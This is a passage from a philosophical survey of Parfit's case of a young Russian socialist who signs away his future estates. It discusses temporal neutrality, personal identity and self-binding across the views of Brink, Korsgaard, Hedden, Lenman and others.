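People also make allowances for values they don't think could be right. A host who regards his guest's dietary rules as superstition may still cook by them. Similarly, the young man could leave the landowner enough to live on, as Viganò's right to an open present would probably require. Parfit's argument shows that the young man can't treat the landowner's conservatism as being as well justified as his own socialism, but not that he may disregard the landowner.

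Parfit also restricts his conclusion to what is rational for someone *given his beliefs*. A man who drinks poisoned wine with no reason to suspect the poison isn't acting irrationally, though he has a very good reason not to drink it. Similarly, the young man may be rational in giving away the land even if the landowner is right that he shouldn't.

### Expecting to grow wiser, or less wise

Someone who expects to grow wiser seems to have a good reason to trust his later values over his present ones. Parfit agrees, but says this is no exception to his rule. If a man thinks he is always growing wiser, and can predict a particular change of mind, he has in effect already changed his mind. Suppose the young Russian thinks running an estate will teach him that small farms ruin their owners. If he really regards this as something he will learn, he already believes it, and he should reconsider the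 gift based on his present beliefs.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, examines a mathematical version of this idea, assuming that what people value depends on what they believe to be objectively valuable. This version uses Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, a person's confidence in something now should equal the average of the levels of confidence he might have later, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If he is certain that tomorrow he will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, he should be 70 per cent confident today. If he thinks tomorrow's figure is equally likely to be 60 or 70 per cent, he should be 65 per cent confident today.

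The principle can be applied to values through Pettigrew's example of Effie, who is twenty and wondering whether to join the army. She expects that by thirty she will either greatly admire a military career or think very little of it, and she finds these equally likely. Suppose that a soldier's life has a value of 9 on one account of what is objectively valuable and 1 on another, and that a civilian's life has a value of 5 on both. Effie is now evenly divided between the two accounts, so for her the value of enlisting is

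0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,

and she is indifferent. If by thirty she is 90 per cent confident in the account that favours soldiers, the value of enlisting will be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If she is 90 per cent confident in the other account, it will be 1.8. The average of 8.2 and 1.8 is 5, which is the value she gives it already. She doesn't have to choose between her present values and her expected future ones, because they give the same answer.

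The young Russian's position differs from Effie's. He thinks that if his values change, they will move away from socialism. If he trusted such a change as she trusts hers, the prospect of it should already have made him less of a socialist. It hasn't, so to be consistent he must think that the change won't come from a better understanding of the question. This gives some sense to the word "corrupted", which Parfit added in 1984, though the young Russian could also regard the change as mere drift, like Parfit's loss of interest in poetry.

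Pettigrew, who favours a weighted average of a person's values at different times, finds the Reflection Principle too restrictive as it stands. Deferring to a later opinion makes sense only if one expects to reach it in a good way. A man who knows that by midnight he will be drunk and certain he can drive home shouldn't be any more confident now that he can.

Parfit also considers the opposite assumption, that people become less wise as they age. He says that people commonly lose their ideals, and often their judgement too. Many poets, for example, make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. A man who believes this has happened to him should give more weight to what he used to value. But Parfit says that such a man would still hold his old beliefs, even if he now cared less about them.

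This could happen to the landowner. Suppose he admits to his wife that he was right about the peasants at twenty-five and has since grown fond of money. Then he still believes that they should have the land, and she can refuse him by appealing to his present judgement. If he says instead that he was naive at twenty-five, he doesn't think he has become less wise, so the assumption gives him no reason to defer to his younger self.

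Parfit thinks neither assumption is more likely to be justified in general. Both could be true of the same man. Twenty years of managing estates might well make the Russian a better judge of farming but a worse judge of what the rich owe to the poor.

### The sceptical argument

If nobody can say in general whether people grow wiser or less wise as they age, giving equal weight to the values one holds at every age may look like a fair compromise. It may also look modest, because the young man would not be assuming that he is more likely to be right now than at any other time.

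Parfit finds this question troubling, but he denies that it supports neutrality within a single life. If the young man ought to give weight to the landowner's values because the landowner is as likely to be right as he is, then he ought to give equal weight to the values of *anyone* who is as likely to be right. That might include his wife, some of the peasants and many people he will never meet. The landowner's values would count, but no more than theirs. Parfit compares someone who reasons this way to the "liberal" in R. M. Hare's moral philosophy, who gives equal weight to the ideals of every well-informed and rational person.

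Parfit thinks the Self-interest Theory is indefensible because it lets the young man favour his own values over other people's, but not his present values over his future ones. If he may favour his own values because he accepts them, he may for the same reason favour the values he accepts now over those he will accept later. But if he may not favour the values he accepts now, it is hard to see why he should care especially about values that will one day be his.

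The landowner may be a better witness than a stranger, because he remembers the young man's reasons, once found them convincing, and has had twenty more years to test them. These are good grounds for listening to him, but they concern what he knows, and someone else could know as much. His wife heard the same arguments when they were young and has watched the same estates for just as long. She also wouldn't gain in quite the same way from deciding that the young man was wrong, though she may expect to share her husband's income.

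Parfit doesn't say whether the sceptical argument succeeds. He accepts that it might be arrogant to assume that one's own values are the best justified. But it may also be absurd to tell someone that he must not value more what he values more, and a person who tried to follow this advice might stop believing in any of his values.

### Brink's defence of temporal neutrality

The philosopher David Brink thinks that neutrality can survive conflicts between ideals. In *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) he considers the charge that a prudent person must be inauthentic. If authenticity means acting on the ideals one sincerely accepts at the time, then someone who holds back for the sake of ideals she will have later seems to be false to herself. Brink argues that authenticity means being true to oneself, which supports neutrality. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010) develops this defence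 and discusses Parfit's Russian. Since a person is extended over time, Brink says, being true to herself means being true to all her reasonable ideals, including those she will have later.

He also answers Parfit's complaint about stopping halfway. A person who gives something up now for a greater good later is compensated, because the same person makes the sacrifice and benefits from it, but a person who sacrifices something for somebody else gets nothing back unless the other person returns the favour. So there is a reason to be neutral between times in one life without being neutral between lives.

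A critic may say that the young Russian is never compensated, because only the landowner enjoys the estates. Brink replies that the agent is the whole person, who acts through his present self much as a nation acts through its representatives. If one looks for compensation within smaller units, it is unclear which units to choose. A momentary slice of a person doesn't last long enough to receive anything, and longer stretches overlap, so any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them.

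Brink also denies that the Russian's change of ideals replaces him with someone else. If it did, prudence wouldn't require the young man to make any sacrifice for the landowner, just as it doesn't require him to make sacrifices for strangers. But psychological continuity survives the change, and connectedness may too. Brink counts the ways a person revises his own beliefs and ideals as psychological connections. If the landowner reasoned his way out of socialism, that reasoning connects him to the young man who believed in it. If somebody had secretly manipulated him into changing his views, he would lack this connection. This is a good reply to anyone who measures connectedness by counting unchanged opinions. It also means that the more carefully the landowner thought about the matter, the less plausible it is that a later self has replaced the young man.

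Many conflicts between present and future ideals are also avoidable. Brink imagines a woman called Before at a fork in the road. Her present ideals favour one route, but she will become After, whose ideals favour the other. He objects that the case treats After's ideals as settled, when they usually depend on which route Before takes. A young socialist's choices probably affect whether he becomes a complacent bourgeois. If his socialism is worthwhile, he can live in a way that preserves it and so avoid the conflict. In Parfit's story, the Russian arranges to dispose of his land but makes no arrangement to keep his ideals. He might have done better to spend the intervening years working among the peasants, though nothing would guarantee that he stayed a socialist.

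When a conflict can't be avoided, Brink thinks the answer depends on the merits of the ideals. If Before's ideals are worthless and After's are valuable, Before has reason to act for After's ideals, whether or not she can see this. If both sets are worthless, she should find a third set. If both are valuable, she should try to leave room for each. For example, a young athlete may have to choose between a sporting career that could damage her health and leave little time for education, and a profession she will care about later. She should look for a way to succeed substantially at both, even if this means moderating one of them. If she can't, she could accept modest success at both, or choose between them by a method that gives each an equal chance, such as a coin toss. Brink concedes that neither option is attractive but thinks such dilemmas are rare.

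Others find even this much neutrality hard to accept. According to Sauchelli, the philosopher Dale Dorsey worries that prudence can be alienating when it requires someone to abandon a project she values deeply for one she hasn't yet taken on. Dorsey responds that reasonable concern for oneself needn't aim at one's own welfare.

Brink and Parfit disagree less than they appear to. Brink never asks anyone to give equal weight to worthless ideals, and he defends neutrality mainly as a claim about the reasons people actually have, whether or not they know about them. Parfit's claim is about what is rational for a person given his beliefs. Suppose the young Russian accepts Brink's advice to respect all his reasonable ideals. He still has to decide whether the landowner's ideals are reasonable, and he can use only his present judgement. Since he thinks they are a corruption, he will leave them out.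 If he is wrong, he has overlooked a reason, but Parfit can accept that.

The advice makes more difference to someone who expects to hold values that she already regards as worthwhile but doesn't yet share. The athlete may have no wish to be a doctor and still see that medicine is a good way to spend one's forties, so she would be sensible to keep up her chemistry. Parfit's argument concerned values that seem worthless or contemptible, so it gives her no reason to stop. The young Russian might similarly admit that wanting to provide for one's children isn't shameful, and keep part of the estates for them. But the athlete is deciding how her own life should go. If the young man is right that the peasants have a claim to the land, he can't set that claim aside just because keeping the land would make his life go better.

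### What the rule allows each man to conclude

Under Parfit's rule, the young man should judge the gift by the socialist values he holds when he signs the document, and the landowner should judge the revocation by the values he holds when he asks for it. If each has thought the matter through, the young man can rationally give the land away and the landowner can rationally try to get it back. The landowner may think his younger self was mistaken, but he can't call him irrational for not acting on opinions he didn't yet have. The young man also can't fairly call the landowner irrational merely for no longer acting on opinions he has given up.

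The rule therefore can't settle the dispute between them, because it is a rule for someone deciding what to do, and two people with different values get different results when they apply it. To decide which of them should have his way, we would need to know who is right about the land, or at least who was in a better position to judge. It isn't enough that the young man's opinion came first, or that the landowner's is more recent, since people can get worse at judging, as Parfit's poets did.

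The rule also allows either of them to compromise. Parfit notes that a person who cares only about his present aims still has a reason to avoid needless conflict with himself at other times, because he is more likely to get what he wants now if his later self has less reason to undo it. The young man might secure most of the land for the peasants more reliably by leaving the landowner a comfortable house and income than by leaving him nothing. He would do this for the sake of the gift, and could do so even if he thought the landowner's values entirely worthless.

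His wife must also judge by her present values, and these may include more than a view about land reform. Even if she now agrees with her husband that the gift was foolish, she may still believe that she ought to keep her word to the young man. That belief is one of her present values too, so she can follow Parfit's rule and still refuse to sign.

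## What an agent owes its earlier and later states

Parfit's rule lets the young Russian and the landowner he expects to become treat each other as opponents, but it leaves open whether they owe each other anything as parts of one life. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to Parfit, Christine Korsgaard argues that a person has to regard whoever acts with his body at other times as the same agent as himself. In later work she concludes that the Russian fails as an agent because he plots against his own future. Brian Hedden, by contrast, argues in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) that every requirement of reason concerns a single time, so a man can undo at sixty what he did at twenty without being irrational at either age.

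### One body and one life to lead

Korsgaard grants, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes her the same person as whoever will occupy her body in the future, but she denies that this settles how she should treat that person. Parfit moves from a claim about what persons are to one about what they have reason to care about, and she thinks he doesn't provide the defence this step needs. Her own reasons for regarding the future person as herself are practical.

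She begins with the agent at a single moment. When surgeons cut the nerves that join the two halves of a patient's brain, the halves can sometimes act separately. One such patient tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. If each half of a person's brain directed the limbs toward a different action, the person would accomplish neither. Everyone has conflicting desires and only one body to act with, so everyone has to resolve the conflicts somehow. A person who deliberates also thinks of himself as choosing between his desires, not as waiting to see which is strongest, so he needs a way of choosing that he regards as his own.

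Korsgaard argues that this unity extends over time because of the kinds of things people choose to do. Careers, friendships and habits of exercise make sense only over long periods. Someone who decides to become a doctor is acting on a plan that will take decades, and without those decades there would be nothing to decide. She writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." A lasting body isn't enough, because a series of agents could use the same body one after another. She also thinks it is misleading to picture these agents as colleagues who need one another's help, since that assumes the present agent already has reasons that don't involve the later ones.

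Parfit compared a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers the comparison to a state, which exists only when people have adopted a way of settling disputes, making decisions and planning together. She thinks practical needs force us to treat a state's identity as more definite than a nation's. A historian can leave it vague when one nation became another, but a new government has to know whether its predecessor's treaties are still in force. The nobleman's wife thinks like the historian when she divides her husband into two selves. He is more like the new government, since he has to decide what to do about a document with his signature on it.

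The body matters to Korsgaard only because people act with it. Thomas Nagel imagined a society that copies everyone over thirty into new matter once a year. Korsgaard would count each series of copies as one person, since it could carry out plans and keep up friendships. She also accepts that two people who communicate can act as a single agent for some purposes. The young Russian and his wife do this when they arrange the gift together, though their plan is against the man he will become.

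The argument shows that a person needs a good deal of cooperation from himself at other times, but not how much. The Russian could finish his education, look after his health and stay married for forty years while disagreeing with his younger self about the land. That one conflict doesn't leave him as helpless as a man whose two hands act on different decisions.

### Changes a person makes and changes imposed on him

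Under Parfit's definition of connectedness, a lasting belief counts as a connection no matter how the person acquired it. Korsgaard gives more weight to what she calls *authorial* connections, which include beliefs and desires that a person has arrived at, decided on or endorsed, but not ones he picked up in childhood and never examined. The young Russian's ideals would therefore count for more than his habits, as long as he had thought about them and not just absorbed them from his friends.

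Authorship also affects which changes a person can survive. Philosophers of identity often tell stories in which a mad surgeon alters someone's memories or character, and readers tend to feel that the original person has gone. Korsgaard suggests that this is partly because the change comes from outside. She thinks that someone can change drastically and remain the same person if the change results from his own actions, or from reactions for which he is responsible. The method doesn't matter. A coward who sincerely wants to be braver might choose an operation over years of practice, and if he ends up with real courage, he has changed himself.

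Susan Wolf suggested that people who accepted Parfit's view would avoid projects that might change them greatly, because they would see such changes as similar to death. Korsgaard replies that this depends on how they expect the changes to come about. The young Russian doesn't make this distinction when he tells his wife that losing his ideals would be the end of him. On Korsgaard's account, as on Brink's, a landowner who had reasoned his way out of socialism would still be the man who asked for the promise, which suggests that he could release his wife from it. He might not be the same man if his relatives had drugged him into conservatism.

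Parfit's story falls between these two cases. Nobody imposes the change on the Russian, but he doesn't seem to decide on it either, because his ideals fade. Korsgaard acknowledges a similar difficulty in a note about people who change drastically after a tragedy or trauma. She doesn't try to resolve it, and says only that people do distinguish, from their own perspective, between changing their minds and having a change imposed on them. We might hold the Russian responsible if he had stopped seeing his socialist friends because their company made him feel guilty, but it would be harder to blame him if he had just grown old and tired.

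A change of values isn't good just because the person chose it. A landowner might deliberately make himself more cynical because his conscience was costing him money. Korsgaard could say that he was still the same person, but he would also have corrupted himself. And a change he didn't choose might be good, for example if somebody slipped a drug into his food that made him kinder.

### The Russian at war with himself

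Korsgaard returned to the Russian in her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, as part of an argument for morality. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett 2011), a critical review of the book, explains the argument and quotes its main passages.

The argument depends on a distinction between private and public reasons. A *private* reason has force only for the person who has it. Suppose two people want the same object, and each thinks he has a reason to shoot the other to get it. If their reasons are private, each can admit that the other's reason is as good as his own and conclude only that he had better shoot first. A *public* reason has force for other people too, so if their reasons were public, each would have to take the other's into account.

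Korsgaard thinks that people need public reasons to hold themselves together over time. If a man's reasons at other times have no force for him now, he stands to himself as the two gunmen stand to each other. She describes the young Russian as "in a condition of war with himself" because he expects to have reasons to keep the estates when he is older, but treats those reasons as obstacles and tries to make sure that his younger self wins. She also thinks that reasons that can have force across different times in a life can have force across different people. Parfit had raised a similar thought as a difficulty, that if the young man must give weight to his older self's values, he may have to give weight to everyone's. Korsgaard welcomes something like this conclusion because she wants to show that anyone who acts must take other people's reasons seriously.

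The same requirement applies to the landowner. If he regards the document merely as a legal nuisance left by a foolish boy, he dismisses his past reasons just as the young man dismissed his future ones. He should at least ask why he signed it and whether those reasons still count. He could do this and still try to get the land back, since a reason can count without being decisive.

Korsgaard's diagnosis depends on how she reads the story. According to Garnett, she says the Russian doesn't expect to become irrational and simply believes he will have different values. That reading fits Parfit's 1973 version, in which the young man speaks only of a "later self". It fits the 1984 version less well, because there he calls that self "corrupted". A man who calls his future values corrupt is judging them by a standard he thinks applies to him at both ages, so he isn't just treating them as facts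 to contend with.

### Garnett's objections

Garnett asks what sort of unity the Russian lacks. A person whose basic values never changed would be more unified in one sense, but Korsgaard can't be asking for this, because nobody can guarantee it. Even a supremely virtuous person might have good evidence that she will lose the ability to respond to some important moral reasons. She might then have a duty to limit the damage in advance. For example, a judge who learned that an illness would make her cruel should arrange for someone else to take over her cases. She would be acting against her future self, as the Russian does, without doing anything wrong.

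Korsgaard could reply that the judge regards the change as a decline, whereas the Russian regards it only as a difference. Garnett answers that the Russian doesn't need public reasons to regard it as a decline. Imagine a young nobleman whose contact with socialism has only strengthened his old-fashioned sense of duty, so that he thinks every nobleman has a reason to give his inheritance to his own serfs. This is a private reason, since it doesn't give anyone else a reason to help those serfs. But it applies to him as long as he is a nobleman, and if he keeps the estates at fifty, he will fail by a standard he accepts now. If he can judge his future self this way using only private reasons, the Russian's case doesn't show that people need public ones.

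Garnett also doubts that an agent needs this kind of unity in order to act. Korsgaard compares agents to houses. Something that gives no shelter isn't a house, and a house that gives poor shelter is defective. Similarly, she thinks that someone with no unity can't act, and that someone with little unity acts badly. But there are several kinds of unity. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own home so that its parts would clash, and republican constitutions deliberately divide power between institutions, but that doesn't make the home or the constitutions defective.

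Korsgaard's fullest example of disunity is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes in, then meets a friend there and goes with the friend to a bar. The noise gives him a headache, so he goes home without the book or a beer, in too much pain to study. Garnett points out that this could happen to someone with excellent principles. The book might be a rare present for his father, and the friend might be someone he hopes to win over. Jeremy would then have a good reason for each change of plan but still achieve nothing.

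The young Russian is hardly like Jeremy. He chooses an end, finds a lawyer, recruits his wife and produces a document that still constrains him decades later. Because he is effective in his youth, Korsgaard needs to show that something is wrong with his life as a whole if she is to show that he fails as an agent. That would be easier if his plans at different ages cancelled each other out.

### How people give up commitments

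Korsgaard also has to explain how people stop being committed to something. Moland's *Commitments of a Divided Self* (2008) examines Korsgaard's earlier book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In that book, Korsgaard says that people act for reasons that come from their *practical identities*, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as teacher, friend or member of a religion. She says that someone who violates a fundamental part of his identity is, for practical purposes, "dead or worse than dead". The young Russian talks in much the same way about losing his ideals. But Korsgaard also says that people can "shed" particular commitments, and that the person who reflects on his desires stands above them and chooses between them.

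Moland argues that this reflective self can't shed anything if it is independent of the person's circumstances, because people usually decide to give something up in response to what has happened to them. A doctor may leave medicine because she hates the way insurers run it, or because her family needs her at home. More often, people give things up without deciding to. Friendships lapse, and someone who used to campaign for nuclear disarmament may come to see world hunger as more urgent.

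Perhaps the reflective self acts later, when the person notices what has happened. Moland considers this defence using the case of someone who realises that a new romance has led her to neglect a friend. She may feel that she has failed herself and get back in touch. Or she may find that her old ideal of friendship matters less to her now, in which case the standard by which she judges has changed. The Russian might likewise realise at forty that he hasn't thought about the peasants for years. His socialism has survived if he is ashamed, but otherwise he only learns by reflecting that he has already lost it.

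Moland also discusses a sudden loss of faith in John Updike's novel *In the Beauty of the Lilies*. The Reverend Clarence Wilmot, a Presbyterian minister in New Jersey, is standing in his rectory wondering whether to take off his jacket when he feels the last of his faith leave him. He hasn't been deliberating about God. Afterwards his voice fails in the middle of sermons, he leaves the ministry, and he eventually sells encyclopedias door to door. He looks for the causes of his loss of faith in his own history, such as his father's wish that he become a minister. Moland thinks he is right to look there, because the man who leaves the ministry is Clarence, with his particular past, rather than a neutral judge who has examined his faith from outside.

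This objection is stronger against the language of two selves in *The Sources of Normativity* than against the 1989 article. In the article, Korsgaard says that people must think of themselves as standing over their desires when they decide what to do, which describes the point of view of someone making a decision and doesn't require a second self. But the article's distinction between authored and imposed changes still doesn't clearly cover the friendship that lapses or the faith that vanishes, since Clarence doesn't choose to become an atheist and nobody makes him one.

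### Requirements that concern a single time

Hedden thinks that rationality doesn't require anyone to be unified over time. He calls this view *time-slice rationality* and develops it in his 2015 book *Reasons Without Persons*. In his review of the book, *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman (2017) reports that the view combines two claims. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at one time. The second is that, in working out what it is rational to think or want now, a person should treat his attitudes at other times as he would treat someone else's. On this view, the young Russian should treat his expectation that he will favour conservative causes at sixty as he would treat the knowledge that some other man favours them.

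Time-slice rationality rests on the idea that a rational person does what makes sense from his own present perspective. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, explains this by comparing two pieces of advice. A person may be unable to use the advice "Follow through on the plans you made yesterday" because he may have forgotten those plans. "Follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday" refers only to what he believes today. Time-slice rationality can allow requirements of the second kind, but it can't treat requirements of the first kind as basic.

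Hedden adds an account of what a person's options are. Suppose a hiker at a creek swollen with melted snow could in fact wade across, but seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. A second hiker has the same beliefs and desires but couldn't get across. Since the two have the same reasons as far as either can tell, the same choices should be rational for both. Hedden concludes that a person's options at any time are just the decisions she can make at that time. Either hiker can decide to wade across, but whether she reaches the other side doesn't depend on her decision alone. For the same reason, a course of action that takes forty years isn't an option for anyone, although deciding to begin one is.

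### Two gifts that cancel out

Hedden tests this account on a variant of Parfit's case. A twenty-year-old Russian is a fervent leftist who knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a binding contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and whatever he does now, at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he makes both gifts, their effects cancel out. At both ages he would rather make neither gift than make both. His preferences rank the four possible outcomes as follows:

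| Gifts | Money he keeps | Rank at twenty | Rank at sixty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing only | $50,000 | 1st | 4th |
| Neither | $100,000 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Both | $0 | 3rd | 3rd |
| Right-wing only | $50,000 | 4th | 1st |

At twenty he does better to sign whatever he expects to do at sixty. To see this, score the outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 from his best to his worst at that age, and let *p* be the probability that he will make the later gift. Signing is then worth

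3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*,

and not signing is worth

2(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 2 − 2*p*.

Signing is better by one point whatever *p* is. At sixty the same reasoning favours the right-wing gift, whether or not he signed the contract. So he makes both gifts and has no money left, though at both ages he would have preferred to keep all of it.

The case has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both keep quiet. People don't usually conclude that either prisoner is irrational, or that the pair forms an irrational agent. Hedden says the same about the young leftist and the old rightist.

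Someone might object that the man can't avoid doing something irrational, because he ought to make each gift but ought not to make both. So there must be something wrong with having preferences that change in this way. Hedden denies that he ought not to make both, because the pair of gifts was never one of his options. Whether he was irrational depends on each decision and what he believed when he made it.

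In one version of the story, the man knows at twenty that he will carry out whatever he decides then. He signs the contract but leaves the later gift undecided, and at sixty he makes it. Hedden agrees that he was irrational at twenty, because he could have decided to make the first gift and not the second. In a second version, he decides to make only the first gift and wrongly trusts himself to stick to that decision, but at sixty he reconsiders and gives to the right. In a third, he believes from the start that nothing he decides at twenty will affect what he does at sixty, so he signs the contract as the best he can do. In these last two versions the money is wasted, but Hedden finds no irrational decision at either age.

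Hedden doesn't excuse every set of preferences that wastes money. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple will pay ten cents for each of three exchanges and end up with what they started with, thirty cents poorer. Hedden suggests that these preferences are irrational even at a single time, because there can't be more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple. The Russian's preferences have no such fault at twenty or at sixty.

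### Replies to Hedden

It still seems foolish to spend $100,000 on nothing. Doody offers an explanation that doesn't require rules about how a person should behave over time. In an imaginary game show, a contestant chooses between a beach holiday in one box and a skiing holiday in another. She first puts a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday, then changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher, which looks irrational. In a second show, she doesn't know which holiday is in which box, so she puts the voucher in the box more likely to hold the holiday she wants. When she learns that she guessed wrong, she gives up the voucher to get that holiday. She loses the same amount as before, but now she seems unlucky rather than irrational.

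Doody thinks the difference is that the first contestant could have hidden her mistake by taking the beach holiday, which would have made her look like someone who knows what she wants. People are social creatures who want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves, and she passed up an easy chance to do so. The explanation would also fit the Russian. If he gave nothing at sixty, he could pass for a man of steady principles, but his second gift reveals that he changed his mind and wasted the first gift.

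The explanation is less convincing when we imagine a man with no audience who cares only about money, since his wasted gifts still look irrational. Doody replies that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such people. Doody leaves open whether time-slice rationality is true and argues only that such behavior would seem irrational even if it were.

Another reply is that a rational agent must be able to make decisions that guide what he does later. Hedden mentions this reply and links it to Korsgaard, among others. On this view, the problem with the man who gives away all his money is his inability to commit himself, not his preferences. According to Lenman, Hedden compares stable intentions to a good memory in his book. Both are useful, but someone who lacks them is unfortunate rather than irrational. This seems right about the man who can't control what he does at sixty, but it may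 be too generous to someone who could keep to his decisions and never tries.

Lenman objects that Hedden cares only whether people have the right attitudes at each moment, not how they came to have them. He imagines a Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random and, by sheer luck, gets every one right. She seems to meet Hedden's standards, but nobody would call her rational. Hedden allows that whether someone holds a belief on a sound basis is a further question, but he either leaves it outside his theory or treats it as secondary.

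Korsgaard thinks that how the Russian came to change his values can determine whether he is still the same agent, while Hedden thinks it makes no basic difference to whether he is rational at sixty. On Hedden's view, a man who became a conservative after years of study and a man who woke up one morning as a conservative could be equally rational if they now had the same evidence and preferences. Even if Hedden is right about rationality, the first man's history would help his wife decide whether to trust his judgement.

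### Whether the young man may bind himself

Korsgaard objects to the young Russian's attempt to bind himself because he treats his later reasons as mere obstacles. But if Garnett is right that a virtuous person can take precautions against her own moral decline, Korsgaard can't object to self-binding as such. To meet her objection, the young man would have to consider how the landowner he will become might defend himself, and find that defense inadequate by a standard that applies to both of them, but he could then sign the same document.

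*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) attributes to Korsgaard the view that someone who forms an intention must identify with a principle that he expects will still guide him when the time comes to act. The young Russian expects to have lost his principle by then, so it seems that, in her sense, he can't intend to hand over the land in middle age and can only arrange for it to go without his help. The paper rejects this view and argues that intention doesn't require identifying with a principle in this way. If that is correct, the young man can commit himself to the gift even though he doubts that his socialism will last.

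Hedden has no objection to self-binding. If the young leftist believes he can settle now what he will do at sixty, he ought to commit himself to the first gift and rule out the second. If he can't, he might still change the choice he will face. Suppose he signs a contract that sends $50,000 to the left only if he later gives $50,000 to the right. At sixty, giving to the right would trigger the other gift and leave him with nothing, which he ranks third. He would therefore keep the whole $100,000, which he ranks second. At twenty he also prefers this to two gifts that cancel out. He would thus avoid wasting the money while following only his present preferences at each age.

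Hedden's comparison between later selves and other people makes it harder to dismiss the moral question of whether the young man may treat his older self this way. In *The Just Soul* (2014), a traveller wants to set off early in the morning, but his friend Doug will want to drink tonight. The traveller can make a deal with Doug, perhaps by promising to stay out late tomorrow, or he can pour Doug's beer down the drain, slip him a sleeping pill and lock him in his room. The paper then describes the same trip, except that the traveller himself will want to drink. Most people would think it outrageous to drug Doug but might forgive a man for locking up his own beer. If a later self has the same standing as a friend, that leniency needs a justification. The young Russian offers his older self no deal but signs away the estates and gives his wife a veto, which is closer to locking Doug in his room.

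### Whether either view shows whose values are better

Korsgaard's demand for unity doesn't favour socialism. A landowner who was a convinced conservative from twenty to sixty would never have been in conflict with himself over the estates. She does argue that only a just person is fully unified, which would rule out an unjust landlord however steady his views were. But Garnett replies that people who live for honour or prudence, or who do whatever they most want, can follow their principles just as consistently. If Korsgaard could establish that reasons are public, the peasants' need for land would be a reason for the landowner as well as for them. That might support the gift, but because of the peasants' need, not because he once promised himself that he would meet it.

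In his thesis, Hedden leaves the question of whether the values themselves are rational to separate argument, saying only that the bad results of a change in preferences don't prove that either set was irrational. According to Lenman, Hedden argues in his later book that for any body of evidence there is exactly one rational set of ultimate preferences, meaning preferences between completely specified ways the world could be. He is even inclined to think that the same set is rational whatever the evidence. If so, and if the Russian's two outlooks reflect different ultimate preferences, his irrationality must lie in what he wants at one age or the other, or perhaps at both, and not in the change itself.

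Hedden supports this claim by arguing that basic truths about what is good can be known without evidence, and that a perfectly rational person would be certain of them. Lenman thinks Hedden reaches this conclusion far too quickly. He doubts that any interesting truths of this kind are independent of human nature and society, and he points out that nobody has preferences between completely specified worlds. Even if Hedden were right, the Russian could know that one of his two outlooks was irrational without knowing which. To find out, he would have to think about who should own the land.

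## Ways of giving weight to both standpoints

If the Russian can't tell which of his two outlooks is right about the land, he could look for a choice that takes account of both. He might look for one he would find acceptable at every age. Or he might score each choice by his outlook at twenty-five and by the outlook he will have at fifty, then combine the scores. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, takes the first approach and uses the Russian as an example.

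### A contract between earlier and later selves

Lenman starts from contractualism, a type of moral theory on which, roughly, people shouldn't treat others in ways they couldn't justify to them. He applies this idea within a single life. At any time, a person should direct his life in ways that he finds acceptable both from his outlook then and from his outlooks at all other times. Lenman calls this the ideal of *normative unification* and also describes it as the aim of "living a life that I can live with living".

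To explain why people need such an ideal, he imagines creatures that don't. Each lives alone, and at any moment it doesn't care what it did earlier or what will happen to it later. It eats plankton, which is always plentiful, so it never suffers for its past carelessness. By contrast, whether a person has friends, savings and good health today depends a great deal on what he did years ago, and most people also care how their lives go as a whole.

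Lenman borrows an example from G. K. Chesterton about a man who wants a blue world. The man would make slow progress by turning one blade of grass blue every day, but none if he changed his favourite colour every day. Lenman thinks a man who kept changing his favourite colour would be bad at living, though not necessarily bad at logic. Unlike Korsgaard, Lenman bases the ideal of unity on what people happen to care about, so someone who didn't care about it would be very odd but not irrational.

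The Russian falls well short of the ideal, because as a young man he despises the reactionary life he expects to lead, and as an older man he is ashamed of his youthful folly. But a person can meet the ideal despite a big change of mind. Lenman imagines Fred, a right-wing Christian conservative, and Frank, a left-wing secular liberal. Frank, unlike Fred, would be proud to have lived as a pioneering trade unionist. Still, they might agree that a successful gangster has wasted his life and that a dedicated doctor has lived well. So a man who started out like Fred and ended up like Frank could become a doctor and approve of his life from both points of view.

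Lenman suggests that the Russian look for a life of this kind and set out to live it, but doesn't say what it might be. The young man could train as a doctor and treat the peasants on his family's estates, and he might still be proud of this at fifty. But that wouldn't decide who owns the land. He could also divide the estates, but whether both men could accept this depends on how much acceptance requires. Neither would think it the best outcome, though each might find it tolerable. If the young man thinks that the peasants have a right to all the land, however, dividing it may seem to him like returning half of what his family stole.

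Lenman admits that there may be no life that the Russian could approve of at both ages, in which case he may have "a problem to which there is no solution". But someone will end up with the land even if the two men can't agree. If the young man signs nothing, he will inherit the estates and the landowner will keep them. If he signs the document and his wife keeps her promise, the peasants will get the land. A rule that requires everyone's agreement therefore tends to favour whoever benefits when there is none, and the young man changes who that is by signing the document.

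### The former neo-Nazi

The ideal seems to give every standpoint in a life a veto, including the worst ones. Lenman considers a teenager called Derek, named after the main character of the film *American History X*, not after Parfit. Derek falls into bad company and becomes a neo-Nazi. As he matures, he sees that the ideology is hateful nonsense and thinks of giving it up for something more humane.

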